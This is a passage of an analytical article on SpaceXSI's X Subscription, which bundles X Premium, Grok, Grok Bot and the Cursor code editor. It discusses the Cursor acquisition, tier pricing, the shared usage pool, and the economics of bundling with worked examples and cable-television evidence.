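# The X Subscription: SpaceXSI's bundle of X Premium, Grok and Cursor as a competitive strategy

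## SpaceXSI and the products in the bundle

The X Subscription is a plan that combines the paid features of the social network X with three AI products: the Grok chatbot, the Grok Bot agent and the Cursor code editor. SpaceXSI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it on October 12, 2026, at prices from $0 to $200 a month. Economists call such an offer a bundle, meaning several products sold together for one price, as in a cable television package.

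SpaceXSI stands for SpaceX Super Intelligence. At the launch, Smith (2026) noted in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X* that the company is the former xAI. It went by SpaceXAI in the summer of 2026. The company already sold all four products on separate bills, largely to different people, and subscribers can keep their old plans if they prefer.

### What each product does and who pays for it

X, which was called Twitter until 2023, is a social network where people publish about 350 million posts a day, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. X is free to use, and most of its revenue comes from advertisers. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes both X and Grok, had revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* estimates that about $1.8 billion of this came from advertising. X also sells a subscription,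 X Premium, in three tiers called Basic, Premium and Premium+. Depending on the tier, subscribers get a checkmark beside their name, tools for people who publish a lot, fewer advertisements and priority in using Grok.

Grok is a chatbot like ChatGPT. It answers typed or spoken questions, searching the web and recent posts on X when that helps, and it also makes images and short videos. xAI released the first version in November 2023 and built the chatbot into the X app that year, but Grok also has its own website and phone apps. The paid tiers there are SuperGrok Lite, SuperGrok and SuperGrok Heavy, and the more expensive ones allow more use and wider access to the advanced models. Companies can buy a team version or pay for an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. Grok is also the name of the family of models that runs the chatbot, and the same models run inside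 Cursor.

Grok Bot launched in beta in August 2026. It carries out jobs, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. The user describes a job in a chat window, and the agent does it on its own virtual machine (a computer simulated in a data centre), signing in to the user's tools and moving between applications. SpaceX told customers that its own staff use it for sales, marketing and expenses, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*, which also noted that the company did not appear to disclose which models the agent uses. The beta was available to subscribers of SuperGrok Heavy and of two expensive Cursor plans, so SpaceX was giving customers of two separate product lines the same extra about two months before it merged the bills. By November 8 it had opened the agent to more plans, and Parvez (2026), in *SpaceXAI Grok Bot availability just keeps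 growing*, warned readers that they would first have to work through a "jumble" of subscriptions.

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code. Anysphere, a San Francisco start-up, launched it in 2023. Early versions mainly suggested the next few lines of code. The current product centres on coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks over many steps. If a developer asks an agent to fix a fault in a payment page, for example, it looks for the relevant files, changes them, runs the tests and tries again if a test fails. Agents can run on the developer's own machine or in the cloud.

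Every such agent needs a language model, and Cursor lets developers choose from several. They can use Composer, which Anysphere trains itself, Grok models, or third-party models such as Anthropic's Claude. The choice affects Cursor's costs, because Anthropic charges it for each request to Claude.

Cursor's customers differ from those of X and Grok. The research firm Sacra estimates that large corporate buyers now account for about 60% of Cursor's revenue, which used to depend more on individual developers. It also counts over 50,000 engineering teams among Cursor's users. Larger organisations negotiate their own contracts, so a plan with listed monthly prices is aimed mostly at individuals and small teams. They make up the smaller part of Cursor's business and have been harder to serve at a profit.

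### How the products came under one owner

Musk controlled X and xAI before SpaceX owned either. xAI, which he founded in 2023, acquired X's parent company on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX gives both dates in its prospectus, where it treats the mergers as transactions between companies under common control. Cursor had outside investors and other interested buyers, so SpaceX had to negotiate for it.

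On April 21, 2026, SpaceX announced that it had obtained an option to buy Cursor. According to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026), SpaceX could either buy the company for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the work the two would do together. *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) described the $10 billion collaboration as the actual deal and the purchase as only a possibility.

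The prospectus, filed six weeks later, gives a more exact account. If SpaceX gave up the option, or if Cursor ended the agreement over a serious breach by SpaceX, Cursor would receive $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees for services. Once SpaceX had signed, buying Cursor therefore cost it only $50 billion more than declining, although it would pay for the company in shares and, after its listing, would have owed the fees in cash. The headline price was high compared with Cursor's recent valuations. Nusca put the company's valuation at almost $30 billion at the end of 2025 and cited reports of talks to raise money at $50 billion.

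SpaceX's shares began trading on Friday, June 12, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). The share sale closed on June 15 and raised about $85.7 billion, as SpaceX announced in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). On June 16, two trading days after the debut, the company said in a regulatory filing that it would go ahead with the Cursor purchase (WTOP, 2026).

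The listing changed what the purchase cost SpaceX's shareholders. The agreement fixed the price in dollars and left the number of shares open:

shares issued = $60 billion ÷ average closing price over the seven trading days before completion

Cursor's owners would receive a smaller part of SpaceX if its share price rose. Asplund calculates that $60 billion was about 5% of SpaceX's market value when the companies announced the option and about 2% when SpaceX exercised it, because the valuation had doubled from $1.25 trillion to $2.5 trillion.

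The purchase took effect on August 14, according to the regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026), and Cursor confirmed the closing in a post. Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* (2026), published on July 8, already described Cursor as acquired, although SpaceX had only agreed to buy it by then. SpaceXSI announced the joint subscription 59 days after the closing.

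### Why SpaceX bought Cursor

Cursor had customers and revenue but little computing power of its own, and it bought much of what it sold from a competitor. Subscribers paid a fixed monthly fee, but each request they sent to Claude cost Cursor money, so a developer who ran agents all day could cost more than the fee brought in. In 2025 Newcomer, citing people familiar with the figures, reported that Cursor's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service) was negative, and that the largest losses came from some individual developers whose heavy use produced large bills from Anthropic.

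Later figures are more precise. The Information reported a gross margin of minus 23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, meaning Cursor spent $123 on serving customers for every $100 they paid. By April the margin had turned slightly positive, according to Sacra, which credits Composer and the routing of requests to cheaper models. However, The Information also named Cursor as an example of a start-up that books part of its computing bill as marketing, which raises the gross margin without reducing the overall loss. Asplund, whose analysis Sacra published after the June announcement, still used a figure of about minus 20%, possibly from an earlier quarter. None of these figures are audited, but they all show margins that were negative or barely positive. The losses came from consumer subscriptions, while business plans made money, according to Forbes reporting relayed by The Decoder.

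Anthropic competed for the same developers with its own coding agent, Claude Code, which it launched in February 2025. By Asplund's account, Claude Code overtook Cursor in annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) late that year and reached $2.5 billion by February 2026. The Decoder noted that Anthropic also subsidised its subscribers more heavily than Cursor did. Cursor could hardly match those discounts while paying Anthropic for its models, so it set out to train better models itself. In April, Cursor wrote that it had been "bottlenecked by compute" and would train on Colossus, xAI's data centre complex in Memphis.

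xAI's difficulty was nearly the reverse. Its two Colossus sites supply about one gigawatt of computing power. SpaceX invested $12.7 billion in its AI segment in 2025, four times the segment's revenue, and reported an operating loss there of almost $6.4 billion. Few businesses used the products: Advisor Perspectives refers to limited business adoption and a series of job cuts and restructurings. Programming was a particular weakness in a market where rivals earned a lot, and Musk himself conceded that Grok "is currently behind in coding", as Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* recalled.

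Programming produces data well suited to training, since a developer's instructions, corrections and design decisions all leave a record and running the code quickly shows whether it works. SpaceX told investors that it expected access to Cursor's data to improve Grok. It also expected coding to create steady demand for computing, and Cursor to bring its models into the daily work of people who had not been using them. SpaceX hedged these expectations, which appeared in a document written to sell shares. In the April announcement, it also mentioned Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", which WTOP thought was probably part of the attraction.

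Whether $60 billion was a sensible price for Cursor depends partly on which revenue estimate is right. Sacra put Cursor's annualised revenue at $4 billion in May 2026, which makes the price 15 times revenue. In June, IDC cited a reported figure near $2.6 billion, close to the $2.7 billion The Information gave in the spring. At $2.6 billion, SpaceX paid about 23 times revenue. The lower estimate seems safer to use because two sources support it.

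SpaceX released the first joint product, Grok 4.5, in July. It trained the model alongside Cursor and pitched it for coding and agent work more than for ordinary chat. Musk called it comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper, and a company chart showed it ahead of Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, Axios reported. Grok 4.6 followed in August, the week the deal closed. Cursor presented it as an early look at what the combined company could build, and promised customers more capable models at lower cost.

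That promise connects the acquisition to the October plan. When a developer in Cursor picks Claude, money goes to Anthropic, whereas a Grok model costs SpaceX only what it spends running its own machines. Accordingly, the subscription price includes usage of Grok models, while customers pay separately for third-party models (SpaceXSI, *Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026).

Even after SpaceX has paid for its machines, however, using them can mean giving up rental income. In May 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic capacity that includes about 325,000 Nvidia processors for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months. At the full rate, that is $15 billion a year, more than four times what the whole AI segment earned in 2025. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for both its own models and this contract.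 If that stops being true, serving subscribers on a flat monthly fee will use computing time that SpaceX could have sold to Anthropic.

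## What The X Subscription sells and at what price

The flat fee covers a weekly amount of that computing time and a set of features on X and in Cursor. SpaceXSI sells the plan in five tiers. The top three have nearly the same features and differ mainly in how much subscribers can use the company's models.

| Tier | Per month | Per year | Included usage | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
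| Free | $0 | – | Limited | A few Grok chats and coding agent requests; posting, replying and following on X |
| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base amount | Grok's chat, voice and image tools; Cursor's agent with the company's own models; on X, a checkmark, creator tools and fewer ads |
| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | Grok Bot; coding agents in the cloud; code hosting and automated code review; access to third-party models at extra cost; no ads on most of X |
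| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | Priority at busy times; sharper and longer videos |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | First access to new products and models |

The annual prices, listed in Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, equal ten monthly payments, a discount of about 17%. All prices exclude tax. SpaceXSI's *Pricing* lists no separate prices for Apple's or Google's app stores, and the company tells customers to buy only through its own website.

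Plus includes Cursor but offers programmers much less than its feature list suggests. The agent runs at medium effort with its fast mode off, and subscribers cannot run agents in the cloud, choose a third-party model or connect an account they already have with a model maker. SpaceXSI recommends the tier for "social creators with limited AI usage". Plus subscribers also earn 6% interest on money in X Money, the network's payment service, if they set up direct deposit. Premium does not require direct deposit.

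### How the shared usage pool works

Each paid subscriber has a single allowance, called the shared usage pool, for all use of the company's own models, currently Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Cursor's Composer 2.5. The pool refills weekly rather than monthly.

Chats in the Grok apps and the Grok tab on X, voice conversations, image generation, Grok Bot jobs and coding agents in Cursor all draw on the pool. The amount deducted depends on the model and the task. SpaceXSI already ran a similar weekly pool for SuperGrok subscribers from June 2026, and its *FAQ* explains that a chat message uses little of that pool, while a high-quality video or a long coding task uses far more.

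A subscriber who uses up the pool can wait for the weekly reset, move to a higher tier or buy prepaid credit, which SpaceXSI calls a top-up. Unused allowance expires at the reset, but credit lasts 365 days, according to Cursor's *Usage and limits*. Subscribers can also set a monthly limit on what they spend on top-ups.

Premium, Super and Ultra subscribers can use third-party models in Cursor, but they pay for every request with prepaid credit, even if they have usage left in their pool. They pay the API list price, which is what a model's maker charges per unit of text without a subscription discount. Paid subscribers can also send requests to Grok from their own software, which SpaceXSI charges for separately.

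The boundary has exceptions in both directions. If a subscriber lets Cursor choose the model in its cheapest automatic mode, the request counts against the pool even when a third-party model answers it. An agent can also hand part of its job to a second agent that runs on a third-party model, and Cursor charges the list price for that part even though the menu still shows Grok or Composer.

A freelance developer who subscribes to Premium might spend her first week building a feature with Grok 4.7 in Cursor, asking Grok in the X app about an error message, and having Grok Bot sort her invoices. All three draw on the same pool of usage, and any she has left on the last day lapses.

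In the second week, a large rewrite uses up the pool by Thursday, and she buys credit to meet her deadline. Model makers charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than an average word, and they charge less for text that the model has recently processed and stored in a cache. Finishing the rewrite takes 2 million tokens of new text, 10 million tokens reread from the cache and half a million tokens of output. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists Grok 4.7 at $2, $0.50 and $6 per million tokens for these, so she pays $12.

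The following week she hits a bug that Grok cannot fix and switches to Claude Opus 5.5. Her pool has refilled, but she cannot use it for Claude. A job of the same size costs $22, at rates per million tokens of $5 for new text written to the cache, $0.20 for rereading it and $20 for output. She is on holiday in the fourth week, so that week's allowance expires unused. She has paid $64 for the month, including $34 in top-ups.

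Composer 2.5 would have finished the rewrite for $4.25. Grok 4.7 is not always cheaper than Claude at list prices, because rereading cached text costs more with Grok. Claude would have cost less if the job had needed the same amount of new text and output but more than about 43 million tokens of rereading. Coding agents reread a lot, so for subscribers the main financial reason to choose Grok is the allowance they have already paid for.

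### What a dollar buys in each tier

The published multiples are enough to compare the tiers with one another:

usage per dollar, relative to Plus = (usage as a multiple of Plus ÷ monthly price) × $8

This gives about 1.07 for Premium, 1.2 for Super and 2 for Ultra. Someone who moves from Plus to Premium pays 3.75 times as much for four times the usage, so the better reason to move is the features. Moving from Super to Ultra doubles the price and more than triples the usage. The extra $100 buys 35 times the Plus allowance, compared with 12.5 times at the Plus rate.

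These prices best suit people who run several agents at once every week. A developer who works in bursts loses the unused allowance from quiet weeks, and one who never uses more than 30% of the Ultra pool could get enough usage from Super at half the price. The best rate goes to the kind of customer who caused Cursor's largest losses in 2025. SpaceXSI has limited that risk by removing Claude from the allowance, but it still has to provide the computing power for heavy Grok use.

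Neither SpaceXSI nor Cursor gives a figure in tokens, requests or dollars for the usage included in the Plus tier. The announcement calls the amount "Base" and the pricing page calls it "Basic". Subscribers can see how much of their pool remains once they have paid, but without a published figure it is hard to compare the plan with a competitor's before buying. SpaceXSI could also change the amount without changing any number in its price table.

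SpaceXSI tells SuperGrok subscribers that an action costs more with purchased credit than with included usage. If that also holds for the new plan, a subscriber who uses the full allowance gets more than $30 worth of Grok at list prices for $30.

Token allowances have to be estimated from the old plans. The blog post *Cursor Pro and SuperGrok usage comparison* relays figures from a post on X of about 716 million Grok 4.5 tokens a month for Cursor Pro, at $20, and about 988 million for SuperGrok, at $30. SpaceXSI promises at least twice the coding usage of the comparable Cursor plan, so Premium should provide at least 1.43 billion tokens a month and Plus a quarter of that, about 360 million. I would not put much weight on these numbers because they rest on one person's measurement.

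According to a reply in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage*, Cursor also sold Grok 4.5 at half price until July 21, so a measurement taken before then would be too high.

### Does Premium replace $90 of subscriptions?

SpaceXSI advertises Premium as combining the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, which it says used to cost $90 a month in total. That total is correct, since SuperGrok cost $30, Cursor Pro $20 and Premium+ $40. X had raised Premium+ to that price from $22 after the release of Grok 3, according to Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release*.

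However, the three plans overlapped, so few people had reason to buy them all. The guide *AI Subscription Comparisons* reports that X's sign-up page in April 2026 sold Premium+ as including SuperGrok. If so, a customer could already get the benefits of all three plans for $60 a month, and the new plan saves $30 a month instead of $60. The guide is a weak source, but Cursor's rules for Grok Bot also suggest that the plans overlap. Cursor's *Plans and billing* places Cursor Pro, SuperGrok and X Premium+ in the same tier for the agent, and a customer with more than one gets only the largest single allowance.

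Someone who paid for both Cursor Pro and SuperGrok may not get more Grok usage from Premium. By the blog's figures, the two old plans together provided about 1.7 billion tokens a month. Premium's promised minimum, twice the Cursor Pro allowance, is 16% below that. SpaceXSI may well include more than the minimum, but it has not published the amount.

Someone who subscribed only to Premium+ saves $10 a month and gains Cursor. Someone who subscribed only to SuperGrok still pays $30 and gains Cursor and the X features. X's ordinary Premium plan started at $8, the price of the new Plus, so its subscribers get some AI usage at no extra cost. X's Basic plan, which started at $3, has no paid equivalent in the new range.

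A developer who had only Cursor Pro pays $10 more for Premium, a rise of 50%. She gets at least double the coding usage with the company's own models, plus Grok and X features that she may not want, but loses the allowance for third-party models. According to the price tracker token-plan.pages.dev, that allowance was $20 a month on Cursor Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Cursor's old Ultra plan. If she used $20 of Claude a month and keeps doing so, her monthly bill rises from $20 to $50.

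The loss is larger at the top tier. Under an earlier promotion, SuperGrok Heavy subscribers got Cursor Ultra free for as long as they kept paying, as Cursor confirmed in the forum thread *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*. A customer in the thread gave the price of SuperGrok Heavy as $300 a month. The new Ultra costs $100 less, which is a good deal for someone who works only with Grok. But if the free Cursor plan came with the usual $400 allowance and a subscriber spent all of it on Claude, the same usage now costs $600.

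The October plan includes no allowance for third-party models, and Cursor had been moving its allowances towards its own models for months before it. In July, Cursor doubled the included usage of Composer and Grok on most self-serve plans but left the third-party allowance unchanged. On August 24, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded that Cursor had removed the words "at least $20" from its description of the third-party allowance, although the plans still included one.

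### Teams and large companies

Teams can buy any mix of Premium, Super and Ultra seats at the individual prices, but not Plus. The old Cursor team seats cost $40 and $120 a month, so the cheapest seat is now $10 cheaper, but only $2 cheaper than the old annual rate of $32 a month. SpaceXSI says the new seats include three times as much coding usage, along with central billing, usage reports and single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their company account.

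Each team member has a separate weekly pool, but the team shares its prepaid credit. Administrators can cap spending, which is useful because team accounts can use automatic modes that send some requests to third-party models and charge them to that credit. For most of these models, Cursor charges teams an extra $0.25 per million tokens, a fee individual subscribers do not pay. This fee would raise the price of the freelance developer's Claude job from $22 to about $25. It applies even when a team uses its own account with the model maker.

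Large companies negotiate a price and get one pool of usage for all their staff across Grok and Cursor. A heavy user can draw on what colleagues leave unused, which members of an ordinary team cannot do.

### Switching and the old plans

Subscribers who stay on an old plan keep its price and features. Others can switch in their billing settings, where SpaceXSI also shows them limited-time offers. At checkout, the company cancels the old subscriptions and refunds the unused time, as Cursor's *Refunds* sets out. Customers who bought Cursor through Apple's App Store must cancel that subscription themselves and ask Apple for any refund. Anyone who owes Cursor for extra usage must pay that bill before switching.

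Cursor's *Pricing* now offers new customers only The X Subscription, and the company says its earlier plans continue for existing customers. A new customer who wants only the code editor therefore has to buy the Grok and X features too. Economists call this pure bundling, whereas in mixed bundling the seller also offers the parts separately. SpaceXSI's pricing page also lists only the joint plan, although its help pages still explain how to manage and upgrade SuperGrok. It is less clear whether X still sells its own Premium plans to new customers, because SpaceXSI and Cursor describe only what existing subscribers can do with them.

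The current pages list the same monthly prices, usage multiples and separate charge for third-party models as the October announcement. The old plans have since become more attractive. Every paid individual Cursor plan now includes Grok Bot, not just the two expensive ones. Grok Bot has its own weekly allowance on the old plans, but on the new plan it draws from the same pool as coding and chat. A Cursor Pro subscriber who likes Claude and has no interest in X has little reason to switch, since they can keep paying $20 and get Grok Bot and some third-party model usage.

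## When selling products together raises profit

SpaceXSI offers new Cursor customers only the joint plan, so it risks losing people who just want the code editor. Bundling can still raise a seller's profit, for reasons economists first worked out by studying the film business.

Hollywood studios used to rent films to cinemas in packages, which was called block booking. The US Supreme Court twice ruled it illegal, reasoning that studios used it to force cinemas to take films they did not want. The economist George Stigler argued in 1963 that this made little sense because a cinema will not pay more for a package than it thinks the films are worth. He proposed that packages let studios charge cinemas with different tastes closer to the most each would pay. Later economists disputed whether this explains block booking, but the arithmetic behind his proposal can be applied to any two products.

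### Two customers with opposite tastes

Suppose a developer and a person who posts on X a lot would each pay at most these amounts a month:

| | Cursor | Grok with X | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $25 | $8 | $33 |
| Frequent poster | $5 | $28 | $33 |

If SpaceXSI sells the products separately, the best price for Cursor is $25. Only the developer buys at that price, but lowering it to $5 so that the poster buys too would bring in just $10. The best price for Grok with X is $28, which only the poster pays. Selling them separately therefore earns $53. A bundle at $33 sells to both people and earns $66. The extra $13 comes from the product each person wouldn't buy separately, which is worth $8 to the developer (Grok with X) and $5 to the poster (Cursor).

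The gain from bundling disappears if one person values both products highly, at $25 and $28, and the other values them much less, at $5 and $8. SpaceXSI could sell the bundle to the first person for $53, or to both people for $13 each and collect $26. The most it can earn from the bundle is $53, the same as from selling the products separately.

Adams and Yellen (1976), in *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly*, extended Stigler's idea by plotting what buyers would pay for each of two products on a graph, which they used to compare separate sale with pure and mixed bundling. Opposite tastes help make bundling profitable, but later work showed that they are not essential. Schmalensee (1981), in *Commodity Bundling*, assumed that valuations follow a bell curve and found that bundling works by making buyers more alike in what they will pay. This can raise profit even when tastes for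 the two products are unrelated, provided that buyers value the products highly enough on average. Bundling also apparently always left buyers worse off than separate sale.

These models usually assume that a buyer values two products together at the sum of their separate values. That is doubtful for Grok and Cursor, because both can answer programming questions. If the developer values Grok with X at only $2 instead of $8 once she has Cursor, she will pay only $27 for the bundle. Selling the bundle to both people at that price earns $54, barely more than selling the products separately.

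When some customers value everything more than others do, a seller can offer several versions of a bundle. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) gives the example of a cheaper version with stock prices delayed by 15 minutes. SpaceXSI's limits on the coding agent in Plus could work the same way. Suppose a limited version is worth $8 to the person with low valuations and $12 to the one with high valuations. SpaceXSI could charge $8 for it and up to $49 for the full version before the second person would prefer the limited one. Selling both would earn $57 instead of $53. The method fails if the limits hardly bother heavy users, because they would then buy the cheap version.

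### Why large bundles suit products that cost nothing to copy

Bakos and Brynjolfsson studied bundles of many information goods, such as articles, songs or television programmes. Their main result relies on the law of large numbers, the principle that averages become more predictable as they include more items. A seller can hardly guess what a customer would pay for one article, but most customers will value a thousand unrelated articles at a similar total. The seller can set a price slightly below that total and sell to nearly everyone.

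Suppose each customer's value for a product is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20, independent of their value for other products. The best price for a single product is $10, at which half the customers buy and the seller collects 50% of the product's total value to all customers. The seller would collect 54% with a bundle of two products and 60% with a bundle of four, for which the best price is about $31. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate that a bundle of 100 products would collect at least 79%. Because SpaceXSI has only four main products, this effect would earn it about 20% more than selling them separately, even if serving customers cost nothing.

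The result depends on marginal cost, the cost of serving one more user or request, being close to zero. A newspaper archive can include an article in every subscription for almost nothing, even if few subscribers read it. When each copy costs money, the seller has to pay for products that some buyers hardly value. On the same $0 to $20 scale, a bundle of two products earns less than separate sale once each costs more than about $2.80 to supply, according to Bakos and Brynjolfsson's thresholds. For a very large bundle, the limit is about $8.20 per product. It drops to about 8 cents if 99% of customers have no use for any given product, which makes it harder to profit from adding a specialist tool to a mass-market subscription.

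### What coding costs do to the example

X's checkmark fits the assumption of near-zero cost well, although removing advertisements gives up some revenue. Cursor does not fit it, because every request to a coding agent takes processor time. Suppose that each coding user costs *c* dollars a month and that Grok and X cost nothing. Separate sale earns 53 − *c*, since only the developer has Cursor. If the poster uses Cursor as much as the developer does, the bundle earns 66 − 2*c*:

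66 − 2*c* > 53 − *c*, and therefore *c* < 13

At a cost of $10 the bundle earns $46 and separate sale $43. At $15 the bundle earns $36 and separate sale $38.

The developer's usage does not affect the comparison, since she has Cursor either way. The risk is that the poster, who would never have bought Cursor at its separate price, uses it heavily at SpaceXSI's expense. A flat fee encourages this because extra requests cost the poster nothing. She may ask an agent to rebuild her website five times for fun, even though each attempt costs SpaceXSI more than it is worth to her.

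On the other hand, AI services cost almost nothing when unused, whereas a physical product costs money to make even if the buyer never uses it. A poster who never opens Cursor adds no computing cost. If she uses it lightly, at a cost of $2 a month, the bundle still earns $11 more than selling the products separately, however much the developer costs to serve.

Mixed bundling would protect SpaceXSI better. Suppose it sold the bundle for $33 and Grok with X for just under $28. The developer would buy the bundle and the poster would buy Grok with X, for a total profit of about 61 − *c*. That is $8 more than separate sale whatever *c* is, and it beats the pure bundle once *c* exceeds $5, the most that Cursor is worth to the poster. Bakos and Brynjolfsson also conclude that mixed bundling does better than pure bundling when there are marginal costs. The example therefore gives SpaceXSI a reason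 to keep selling a plan without Cursor, unless it expects most people who do not program to ignore the tool. However, a single range of plans is simpler to sell and support, which may be worth more than the savings.

### How a shared pool limits the cost

The weekly usage pool caps *c*, and someone who spends the week making videos has less usage left for code. With separate allowances, she could use up both.

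In the example, SpaceXSI could rule out a loss from bundling by choosing a pool that costs less than $13 a month to serve even if the poster spends all of it on code. But a smaller pool makes Cursor less valuable to the developer. The weekly reset prevents subscribers from using a month's allowance in two days, so SpaceXSI can keep less computing power ready for sudden demand.

If a full Plus allowance costs *k* dollars a month to serve, the published multiples imply maximum monthly costs of 4*k* for Premium, 15*k* for Super and 50*k* for Ultra. Premium's $30 fee covers a subscriber who uses the full allowance as long as *k* is below $7.50. The limit is $6.67 for Super and $4 for Ultra. Average costs should be lower because many subscribers will leave part of their allowance unused, but Ultra subscribers, who pay $200 a month for usage, probably intend to use it.

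### Own models and the India plan

SpaceXSI lowers the cost of filling that pool by using its own models, because a rival's price includes the rival's profit and some of its research costs. Training a model is also expensive for SpaceXSI, but that cost does not grow with each request.

Quartz (2026) reported list prices in July of $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. A month's work with 4 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens would cost $14 with Grok and $45 with Claude, ignoring discounts for cached text. The Claude bill is far above the $13 limit in the example. The Grok bill is only $1 above it, and SpaceXSI's own cost is presumably lower than the list price. The same usage would cost $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

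A cheap model helps only if customers will use it. Composer 2.5 came third behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, though it did better on Cursor's own benchmark. A developer who finds the included models too weak will value the bundle at less than $33 and may also pay for Claude.

Cursor's Start plan in India is the best evidence that a company can sell coding agents cheaply on its own models. The plan launched on July 28, 2026, at ₹649 a month, about $7 including tax and roughly a third of the price of Cursor Pro. It covers Grok and Composer but no third-party models. Subscribers who reach the monthly limit cannot buy more usage, and Cursor pauses their AI features until the next billing cycle, which caps how much each subscriber can cost the company.

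In *Cursor's $7 India plan runs on its own AI models*, Popa (2026) reports that Simon Green, Cursor's head of Asia-Pacific and Japan, called the plan sustainable and not a loss leader. Popa attributes this to the choice of models, since renting the most expensive ones makes cheap plans lose money. Cursor could not have counted on light use to sustain the plan, because it had more than 3 million users in India and wrote that they ran more agent requests per developer than users anywhere else.

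Green had an obvious interest in calling the plan sustainable, and Cursor has not published the plan's running costs. The price also reflects what Indian customers can afford. Cursor verifies an Indian phone number, so it can charge less in India without lowering its price elsewhere. But less than three months later, SpaceXSI put a similar offer on sale worldwide. Cursor now directs new Indian customers to The X Subscription and names the $8 Plus tier as the comparable plan. Plus adds the Grok apps and X features but lacks the cloud agents that came with Cursor Start.

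SpaceXSI evidently expects its own models to support such a price outside India too. That would be a considerable change from April, when, according to Sacra, Cursor was still losing money on individual developers.

### Computing power that could earn rent

The cost *c* also includes opportunity cost, which here is the rent SpaceX gives up by using its machines to serve subscribers. Suppose serving a coding user costs $4 a month when the machines would otherwise stand idle, but $16 when another company would have rented them. The bundle earns $9 more profit than separate sale in the first case and $3 less in the second.

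Google, like Anthropic, has agreed to use SpaceX's data centres, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). Anthropic's rent is $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 processors, or about $3,850 a month per processor. To earn as much from subscriptions, SpaceXSI would have to serve 128 Premium subscribers or 19 Ultra subscribers with each processor, even if it counted their whole fee as payment for AI. A processor can work on many requests at once, so this may be easy with people who chat a few times a day. It would be harder with 19 developers who keep several agents running around the clock.

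The rent is also much larger than any likely income from the new plan. SpaceXSI would need almost 42 million Premium subscribers to match it. SpaceX's AI revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.6 billion in the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing leases, Cursor and Grok among the causes. At the full rate, Anthropic's rent is $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of SpaceX's third-quarter AI revenue.

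SpaceX still has reasons not to rent out every processor. Tenants want large blocks of capacity for long periods, while subscribers can use whatever is free at a given hour. SpaceX is also adding capacity quickly, with $15.8 billion of capital spending on AI in the second quarter. And Anthropic's monthly payment overstates what SpaceX gains from renting to it, because the capacity helps a direct competitor of Cursor. Still, the more easily SpaceX can find tenants, the more rental income it gives up by letting subscribers use agents freely for a flat fee.

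### Evidence from cable television

Economists have studied bundling most closely in cable television, where households buy packages of channels. *The Welfare Effects of Bundling in Multichannel Television Markets* (Crawford and Yurukoglu, 2012) simulated what would happen if American distributors had to offer each channel separately. The paper used data from 1997 to 2007 on the packages, prices and subscriber numbers of more than 8,000 local cable systems, as well as ratings for about 50 channels, to estimate what households would pay for each channel. It assumed that people value a channel more the longer they watch it. The simulation combined these estimates with estimates of the fees that distributors paid to channel owners.

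When Crawford and Yurukoglu kept those fees fixed, separate sale made consumers 19.2% better off and reduced the industry's profits by 12.7%. The direction of these changes fits the theory that bundling lets sellers collect more of what their products are worth to buyers. But channel owners would not keep their fees fixed, because a channel on its own sells mainly to its keenest viewers, and its owner can do better by charging more. After simulated negotiations, fees rose by 103%, and distributors passed the increase on. Consumers then ended up somewhere between 5.4% worse off and 0.2% better off. The industry's profits rose by 4.8% in the main simulation, so bundling was not the most profitable arrangement for distributors and channel owners combined.

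The outcome depends heavily on how much the fees rise. If they rose by half as much, consumers would gain 18.5%, and if they rose by twice as much, consumers would lose 27.6%. The study leaves out long-run changes, such as channels closing or spending less on programmes.

The simulation with fixed fees is the closer comparison for The X Subscription, because SpaceX owns all four products and doesn't have to negotiate fees with outside suppliers. Negotiations matter more for Claude, which SpaceXSI has left out of the flat fee. Even so, the 12.7% figure is a poor guide to what SpaceXSI might gain. Cable packages contained dozens of channels, so differences in taste could average out more than they can across four products. Most households in the simulation could choose only between one cable company and two satellite services, whereas a developer can choose among several coding agents or pay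 for more than one. A distributor also pays the same fee for a channel however much a household watches it, while SpaceXSI's costs rise with every request.

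## X's users as a market for Grok and Cursor

Most people on X came to read posts for free, so SpaceXSI has to persuade them that an AI subscription is worth having at all. At the end of March 2026, X and Grok together had about 550 million monthly users, of whom about 117 million used Grok's features. Around 4.4 million subscribers paid for X and 1.9 million paid for Grok.

### What the counts include

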